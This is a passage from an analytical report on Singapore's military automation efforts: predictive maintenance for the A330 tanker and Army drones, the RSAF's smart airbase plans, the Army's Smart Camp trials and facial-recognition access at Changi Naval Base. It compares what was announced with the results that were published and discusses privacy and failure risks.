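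These announcements show what the partners agreed to build, but it is harder to find out what they finished. The tanker's pipeline was the furthest along. It was still being tested in March 2024, but Airbus and DSTA expected to start using it within weeks.

Airbus and DSTA also announced completed data analytics models on 4 March (Air Times, 2024). Asian Military Review's *Airbus and DSTA unveil data analytics models for optimised A330 MRTT maintenance* reports that the models use in-flight measurements to detect unusual behaviour in the tanker's refuelling systems before a failure. It describes their "potential" to let the RSAF adjust its servicing schedule for the components involved. FlightGlobal also reported that the models could assist with predictive maintenance.

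This is a projection, and it leaves out the important step of changing the maintenance schedule. If technicians still have to carry out every scheduled service, the models may prevent some failures but will add inspections without removing any work. Neither partner said whether the RSAF had changed its schedule or how many real faults the models had found.

### Why a small fleet needs other people's data

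Singapore has six A330 tankers. Suppose, for illustration, that a refuelling part fails once every ten years on each aircraft. The RSAF would see about six failures in a decade, too few to train a model and test it on separate failures. A manufacturer with data from 60 such aircraft would see about six a year. ST Engineering's *Transforming predictive maintenance in MRO* lists the same obstacles across the repair industry: limited historical data, rare failures, and restrictions on sharing data.

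Airbus also signed a contract to analyse data from the refuelling boom, the rigid pipe that passes fuel to another aircraft, on Australia's A330 tankers (Airbus, 2021). It has not said whether it used Australian data in the models for Singapore. Pooling data from the two fleets would help, but two air forces may fly the same aircraft in different climates and at different rates, so a model trained on one fleet needs testing on the other.

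The boom is also a hard place to start, because airlines do not refuel other aircraft in flight and only military fleets have experience to learn from. John Sneden, a US Air Force official responsible for engines, told McDonald (2026), in *USAF adopts predictive maintenance AI tools to speed sustainment efforts*, that the service typically uses predictive tools on commercial-style engines, where it benefits from commercial experience with the same tools. The A330 was originally an airliner, so its engines should benefit in the same way.

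A small air force could do some of this alone. Anomaly detection mainly needs a record of healthy behaviour, which six aircraft produce every time they fly. It is much worse at predicting how long a part will last, which an engineer needs to know before postponing a service.

Sharing maintenance data also carries risks. An outsider who obtained the records could learn how often the RSAF flies and which aircraft are out of action, so the data pipelines need to be secure. A manufacturer that recommends replacing a part may also sell it, which gives it an incentive to recommend unnecessary replacements. Airbus describes the tanker models as part of its "performance-based services". Such contracts usually tie payment to results like aircraft availability, which would weaken that incentive, but the terms of Singapore's contract are not public.

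### The RSAF's own systems

The RSAF and DSTA have also been developing a Smart Fleet Management System. MINDEF's *The Republic of Singapore Air Force's Smart Air base of the Future* (2018) said that the management system would analyse aircraft data and recommend maintenance before an aircraft system failed or a problem became complicated. According to MINDEF's *New Technology Enablers for the Republic of Singapore Air Force's Smart Airbase* (2021), the RSAF was still "planning for future trials" of it, while the automated inspection of aircraft in hangars had reached trials.

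Later sources mention predictive maintenance only briefly. In its 2023 awards, MINDEF's *IGNITE Innovation Symposium* credited an RSAF engineering group with data analytics for diagnosis and "future Predictive Maintenance", so the group was apparently not yet predicting faults. The 2024 awards recognised another group for a kit that analyses data from the F-15SG's landing gear. Defence Pioneer's *Innovations for a safer and more efficient operational environment* (2024) reports that the kit monitors voltage signals in real time. This could help a technician find a fault, but neither account describes using the kit to predict one. The group saved about 25,000 hours of work across 73 projects in 2023, but MINDEF did not give the kit's share.

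The RSAF made more progress with spare parts. Staff used to enter each order by hand and then wait for delivery from the main supply depot. In the system MINDEF described in 2022, a model predicts demand and orders parts in advance, so that engineers have them when needed. The RSAF trialled it on Chinook helicopters and planned to extend it to other aircraft. MINDEF did not publish how much time the trial saved.

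Forecasting demand is easier than forecasting a particular failure. If a fleet uses about four filters a month, a depot can stock four without knowing which helicopters will need them, and any extra filter will usually be used later. The two methods also work together, since the depot can send a part to an aircraft after a warning about it. The Singapore students suggested in 2019 that a different inventory model could meet demand with less stock.

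Predicting a fault does not help if the supplier cannot deliver the replacement part. When a control unit for the S-70B naval helicopter's emergency lighting became unavailable, RSAF engineers modified existing components to keep the aircraft flying, according to MINDEF's *IGNITE Innovation Symposium 2026 Award Winners* (2026). Faster supply can also reduce the need for prediction, because unexpected faults then cause less delay. The Army's maintenance formation now 3D-prints a spare for its anemometers, which measure wind speed, in two days instead of waiting 90.

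### The Army's drones and the missing results

The same formation, Maintenance and Engineering Support, developed the Telemetry and Analytics System for the Army's drones. A plug-in logger records each drone's condition and use, which soldiers previously wrote down by hand. Software makes predictions from the data and triggers maintenance when a drone needs it, and a dashboard displays the results. MINDEF's *Innovative Initiatives by Singapore Army's Maintenance and Engineering Support* (2018) reported that the system had cut technical investigations from 48 hours per drone to eight.

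MINDEF said that the Army had already implemented the system across its drone fleet, so the result appears to come from regular use. It measures how fast engineers investigate a drone, not how well the software predicts faults. A good flight log could account for the whole gain, because engineers would no longer have to reconstruct what happened. The Army also halved repair times for tracked vehicles that year without using prediction. It opened a workshop with ST Engineering inside a camp, so the vehicles no longer had to go to the company's depot.

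Neither MINDEF nor DSTA has published availability, cost or accuracy figures for predictive maintenance in 2025 or 2026. Speaking about AI in aerospace in February 2026, Zaqy Mohamad cited an Airbus product for airlines and ST Engineering's repair business as examples of predictive maintenance, but not the RSAF. DSTA's *Driving Dialogue and Partnerships at Singapore Airshow 2026* (2026) reported that the A330 tanker had gained full certification for automatic refuelling, but gave no update on DSTA's maintenance models. MINDEF gave precise savings for several other projects in its innovation awards that July.

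The ministry has a good reason to keep aircraft availability secret, since an adversary could use it to work out how many fighters Singapore could launch. Publishing the share of generator alarms that turned out to be real would reveal much less. Outsiders could combine that figure with the share of faults missed and rough costs to check whether the S$1 million projected in 2018 was realistic.

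## Smart airbases and smart camps

Even a well-maintained fighter needs people on the ground to inspect it, arm it and clear its way to the runway. Others repair the runway after an attack and guard the perimeter. RSAF's *Air Power Generation Command* describes the single command responsible for this work. DSTA and the RSAF have been trying to automate most of these jobs since 2018, and DSTA has worked with the Army on a similar effort in its camps. Most of the savings MINDEF has reported come from better machines and ordinary software, with little sign of AI.

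### The airbase plan, job by job

In March 2018, MINDEF planned to use hangar sensors and unmanned ground vehicles to check aircraft before and after each flight. Drones would look for runway damage, and ground vehicles would help repair it. At the perimeter, unmanned systems would work alongside security troopers, video analytics would detect intruders, and "drone-catcher" drones would take down stray drones. Facial recognition would control entry. The Smart Fleet Management System, also part of the plan, would predict faults. Decision support software in the base command post would use data from the base's systems to recommend actions. Launch and recovery had no dedicated system, but the software would suggest taxi routes around any damage.

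By June 2021, MINDEF had added a weapons loader and self-driving vehicles, and no longer mentioned facial recognition. Later statements are much shorter. MINDEF's *Exercise Rover 2025* (2025) says that troopers tried out an unmanned ground vehicle for security in May 2025. GBP's *Focus on Resilience* (2026) reported in February that the Chief of Air Force, Major-General Kelvin Fan, said the RSAF was adding "smart digital capabilities" and unmanned vehicles at Tengah and Changi air bases. The table compares these statements.

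| Job | Plan, March 2018 | Status, June 2021 | Status, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect aircraft | Hangar sensors and ground vehicles | On trial | Not mentioned |
| Arm aircraft | Not in the plan | One-person loader due in service that year | Not mentioned |
| Assess runway damage | Drones and decision support | Drones on trial | Not mentioned |
| Repair the runway | Ground vehicles to help | Software to rank repairs; vehicles not mentioned | Not mentioned |
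| Guard the perimeter | Unmanned systems and video analytics | Trials of patrol drones planned | Ground vehicle on trial |
| Control entry | Facial recognition | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Move people and supplies | Not in the plan | Self-driving vehicles on trial | Unmanned vehicles being added, purpose not stated |

In July 2026, MINDEF gave the Air Power Generation Command its top innovation award, partly for taking the Smart Airbase from vision to "operational reality". The citation does not name any systems or give any figures. The command had won the same award in 2018, when its commander said that it had succeeded in "pushing the smart air base vision" (Koh, 2018, *MINDEF, SAF saves $158m through innovation; launches IPPT PayNow*). Some of the systems are probably in use by now, but the public record does not show which ones, and the RSAF has good reasons not to describe how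 it defends its bases.

Fan's choice of Tengah and Changi makes sense because Paya Lebar, where the RSAF tested its self-driving vehicles, will relocate in 2030 or beyond (MINDEF's *Reducing Frequency of Flights from Paya Lebar Airbase Before its Decommissioning* (2025)). The air force is moving to a new runway as part of the relocation (CNA's *RSAF moving to new runway as part of Paya Lebar Air Base* (2026)). With fewer bases, each runway matters more. In January 2026, Kenneth Tiong, an MP, asked whether putting aircraft in fewer places would raise the risk from a first strike, and the minister replied that the decision had been "a carefully considered one" (MINDEF's *Parliamentary Question on the Relocation of Paya Lebar Air Base* (2026)).

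### Finding and ranking runway damage

Ground crews traditionally assess a damaged runway by eye, which takes time and puts them in the open after an attack. The RSAF began testing drones for the job in January 2018.

One operator controls several drones because an algorithm that DSTA integrated lets them coordinate their routes. If a drone drops out, for instance because its battery fails, the others reorganise and continue the task. The drones carry cameras, infrared sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, so they can work by day or night (The Straits Times' *Mighty tech*).

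Software then detects and classifies damage, for example by crater size, and the drones share the results in real time. Finally, a decision support system ranks the repairs by which aircraft the base needs to launch.

The most urgent crater to repair is the one that opens a long enough strip for take-off, which may not be the largest. Suppose a runway is 2,700 metres long, a fighter needs 1,500 metres, and there are craters at 600, 1,400 and 2,200 metres. Filling the middle crater opens a strip of about 1,600 metres. Filling either of the others opens at most 1,400, so a crew that started with one of those would have to fill a second before the fighter could take off. Ranking the repairs, like matching weapons to targets in CCIS, does not need machine learning, which is more useful for recognising the craters.

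The example also shows that the software's recommendation depends on accurate detection. If the drones miss a crater at 1,000 metres, the software will recommend an unusable strip, and a pilot may discover the crater only during take-off. A false alarm is less serious, though it can send a repair team to the wrong place. The Straits Times reported in 2018 that the algorithms could help detect an object as small as a drink can, but did not report how often they did so. Military Expert 5 Tommy Ong, who headed airbase operability systems, told the newspaper that algorithm development was one of the main challenges. He did not expect perfect software at the outset and wanted it to keep learning. Its progress may be slow because a peacetime air force has few pictures of bomb damage to its own runways.

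MINDEF's descriptions mention craters but not unexploded bombs, which a team would have to find and clear before starting repairs. In DSTA's *Taking Flight with Smarter Airbases* (2021), Lee Wei Xin, who managed the drone project, described connecting the drones to the base's command and control systems as future work. Zaqy Mohamad watched a runway repair demonstration at Paya Lebar in October 2022, but MINDEF's *Zaqy Mohamad Affirms the RSAF's Robust and Resilient Air Base Readiness Capabilities* (2022) does not mention drones in the repair.

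### Inspecting and arming aircraft

In 2018, MINDEF planned to replace engineers' checks before and after each flight with sensors and ground vehicles. Sensors were on trial by that October. In 2021, the ministry said that better algorithms were helping the hangar sensors detect and classify defects, and that trials of the ground vehicles had begun. It did not explain what the sensors measured or which defects they could find.

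One example is a civilian system made by ST Engineering, in which a drone films the outside of an airliner, algorithms mark possible defects in the images, and an inspector reviews them (AviationPros' *ST Engineering Authorized to Perform Aircraft Inspection Using Drones*). The time saved depends on how many harmless marks the inspector has to review, and the camera cannot see faults behind panels.

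The RSAF has clearer results from tools with no obvious AI. Three people in protective equipment used to crawl into a Chinook helicopter's fuel tank and inspect it for up to eight hours. With SwiftEye, a robotic arm in regular use, one person does the job from outside in an hour, according to PIONEER's *Robotic Inspection Arm, 3D-Printed Light Mount Win Innovation Award*. An automated Chinook wash that the RSAF developed with DSTA needs 80% less manpower and 60% less water, Fan said in Asian Defence Journal's *Major General Kelvin Fan, Chief of Republic of Singapore Air Force*. Air force engineers also built a kit that spins a wheel-speed detector on the F-15SG during tests, a job they used to do with a pneumatic drill. MINDEF said the kit saved the team 83% of the hours.

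The munitions loader needs one operator instead of three, which MINDEF described as a saving of "up to 66%". MINDEF credited data analytics and robotics, but the design suggests simpler reasons. In *Singapore Airshow 2020*, Kelvin Wong described a prototype by the Singapore company HOPE Technik, in which one person controls the lifting arm, loading table and vehicle from a single panel. Its Mecanum wheels have rollers around their rims, so it can move sideways or turn on the spot. The company's lead engineer told Wong that crews with ordinary loaders commonly make 10-point turns to get a weapon into position.

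Wong's *Singapore air force boosts smart airbase initiative* later identified this machine as the RSAF's loader. MINDEF expected to deploy it by the end of 2021 but did not say how many it had bought. There appears to be no public confirmation that it entered service, so the 66% is best treated as a projection. The figure also covers only the loading team, so it is little guide to how many people a base needs to arm a squadron.

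### Base transport and patrols

The self-driving vehicles were commercial models that could carry nine passengers or a tonne of supplies. The Army tested them at Kranji Camp, and the RSAF tested them at Paya Lebar. MINDEF's *Autonomous Vehicles in the SAF* describes fixed routes, rides that users would book through an app, and traffic lights that would give the vehicles priority at some airbase junctions. The Navy planned to use a smaller transporter to carry spare parts from a warehouse to the wharf at Changi Naval Base. The passenger vehicles had a safety operator on board during the trials, so they could not reduce the manpower needed for driving until the SAF trusted them to run without an operator.

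In 2021, MINDEF planned to have one person control several patrol drones that would detect, identify and track intruders and send back live video. In 2025, troopers tried a ground vehicle at a temporary helicopter site on a golf course. MINDEF said the vehicle would "augment" the troopers, but did not say how many people it might free up.

### What the Smart Camp replaced

The Army's Smart Camp, by contrast, is meant to save soldiers time on daily routines and make National Service less tedious. MINDEF's *Smart Camp Development* (2018) announced the idea in June 2018. Tham's *Smart Camp, Safety App* (2019) reported that a six-month trial at Stagmont Camp and Kranji Camp III was due to end in September 2019.

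The Camp Companion app replaced paper attendance sheets, notice boards and phone calls to book facilities. Soldiers scanned a palm at the gate, and the system recorded them as present. This was harder to cheat than a paper register, which a friend could sign for an absent soldier. Soldiers could also use the app to report hazards and track their reports.

Soldiers chose their cookhouse meals a week in advance, which was expected to reduce food waste because the cooks knew how many of each to make. They could check in the app whether the cookhouse was crowded, and they registered for a meal with a face or palm scan, which was faster than scanning their military identity card. The cookhouse used computer vision only to recognise faces, and the advance orders would work just as well with identity cards.

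Soldiers used to sign for a rifle on paper at the armskote, the SAF's term for an armoury, while a storeman compared the signature with a specimen. In the trial, they scanned their identity card and face and drew the weapon themselves. Each weapon had a radio tag, and cameras with video analytics detected which items were present. The tag identified the particular rifle, while the cameras could reveal an empty slot even if someone had taken the rifle and left its tag behind.

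In the *DSTA-Enterprise Singapore Joint Innovation Call for Smart Camp Solutions*, the two agencies asked companies to demonstrate a secure 40-rifle rack with computer vision. For general equipment, they wanted a rack that would light up the right compartment and flag a wrong withdrawal.

In the workshop, technicians filled in checklists and read manuals on a projected display, which is practical when their hands are greasy. The system used their entries to generate orders for parts. In 2018 the Army had also planned software to help diagnose faults, but MINDEF did not list it among the components on trial. Without that software, the system only digitises routine workshop tasks.

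One soldier in the trial told Tham that writing in the books had been "much slower". MINDEF has published no measured time savings for Smart Camp, but it has published an estimate for a separate app, Smart In-Camp Training, which helps citizens and their commanders manage recall training. The Army and DSTA developed the app to replace paper forms and scattered information. Based on regular use, MINDEF estimated in 2026 that it saved 65,176 man-days and about S$8.3 million a year. MINDEF describes no AI features in the app.

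### Whether the rollout kept to schedule

After the trials, MINDEF announced in June 2022 that it would introduce the common parts of Smart Camp at Stagmont in 2023, at Clementi and Kranji in 2024, and at the remaining Army camps from 2025. There appears to be no public confirmation that it did.

Two projects from 2024 are poor evidence of progress on the Smart Camp schedule. ST Logistics' *Autonomous Techstore at Kranji Camp 3* (2024) reports that the Chief of Army opened an unmanned spare-parts store at the camp in March, and describes the supplier's plan to build more across the island. But ST Logistics' *Featuring the Autonomous unmanned tech Store (ATS)!* (2019) reports that the Army opened the first such store at Jurong Camp I in 2019. This was well before the Smart Camp schedule existed. Mothership (2024) reported in July that unmanned convenience stores had opened at Clementi and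 Kranji, among other places. These let soldiers buy snacks at any hour, but a supermarket chain runs them.

The Army was therefore automating services at two of the camps planned for the rollout, in the planned year. This makes it somewhat more likely that the rollout went ahead, but it does not show that soldiers there now use face scans to draw rifles.

### Smart Base Access at Changi Naval Base

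The Navy and DSTA worked to speed up visitor entry to Changi Naval Base. Visitors waited up to two hours at the pass office, and their hosts then had to escort them everywhere. In October 2017 a joint team won funding for a prototype. *RSN-DSTA Team Tests Smarter Way to Access Bases* (Tan, 2017) describes how a visitor would submit personal details and a photo through an app, then receive an electronic pass on the phone after an automated background check and the host's approval. The system would check both the pass and the visitor's face at the gate, using an off-the-shelf product from the French company Idemia.

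MINDEF projected in March 2018 that the system could save S$160,000 a year at Changi by reducing security staff. This may understate the benefit, because it does not seem to count visitors' time. If 200 visitors a day each saved half an hour, they would save 25,000 hours over 250 working days. Valued at more than S$6.40 an hour, that time would be worth more than the projected S$160,000. Much of the gain would come from doing the paperwork before arrival, with or without facial recognition.

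By 2019 the team had added Bluetooth and GPS tracking to follow visitors inside the base and raise an alert if they strayed. MINDEF's *IS19 Innovation Projects* describes this as part of a testbed at Changi with up to 2,000 residents and visitors. A related project would use cameras to track people and vehicles by face, general appearance and licence plate, and assess whether to combine the results with visitors' digital identities.

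The project then seems to disappear from public view, and nobody has reported whether Changi saved the S$160,000. MINDEF may have dropped the project, renamed it or absorbed it into another system. The OneNS app, which was under development at the same time, was also meant to make it easier to enter camps. Video analytics was installed in at least one MINDEF building, the new Central Manpower Base. DSTA's *Delivering an integrated one stop service hub* says it improved security there while using fewer people.

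### Biometric data and what happens when systems fail

Soldiers can't replace a face or a palm as they would a lost identity card, so leaked biometric data could cause problems for years. Combining face recognition with location tracking would make a leak more serious, because the records would show who visited a base, when, and where they went. In its public descriptions of these projects, MINDEF does not say how long it keeps such data, who can search it, or whether it deletes a conscript's scans when he leaves.

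The published rules mostly concern networks and phones. DSTA and Enterprise Singapore barred companies from putting computer-vision training images on public networks or cloud services, but allowed soldiers' phones to use public networks for transactions involving general equipment. In July 2026 Chan said that the SAF divides its camps and bases into zones with different rules for personal devices, and that it had detected no breaches from fitness trackers (MINDEF's *Parliamentary Question on Military Operational Security Risk From Fitness Tracking App Data* (2026)). A camp app needs similar care, since an adversary could use live attendance data to work out how many soldiers are in a camp.

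Errors matter even without an attack. If 2,000 people pass a gate each day and the system wrongly rejects 1% of them, a guard has to deal with 20 authorised people. Accepting an impostor is much rarer but worse. Making the system stricter reduces that risk but lengthens the queue, because it rejects more authorised people. MINDEF has not published the rate of either error, and both affect how many guards a base needs.

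The self-driving vehicles have the best documented fallback. They slow down and sound a bell when they detect an obstacle, passengers can press an emergency stop, and a person can drive them manually. If one runway drone fails, the others can cover for it, but if jamming grounded all of them, the RSAF would presumably have to send people to check the runway. Fan counts smart airbases among the ways to keep operating under "disruption and degradation". They can help, but every networked system also gives an attacker something else to disrupt. The base therefore has to keep enough trained people to work without these systems, which limits how much manpower automation can save.

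The armskote has the same problem on a smaller scale. Soldiers mobilising during a power cut need their rifles immediately, so a failed face scan there is more serious than one at the cookhouse, which only delays lunch. A key and a paper register would solve this, provided someone in the camp still knows how to use them. MINDEF has not said whether the smart armskotes still have either.
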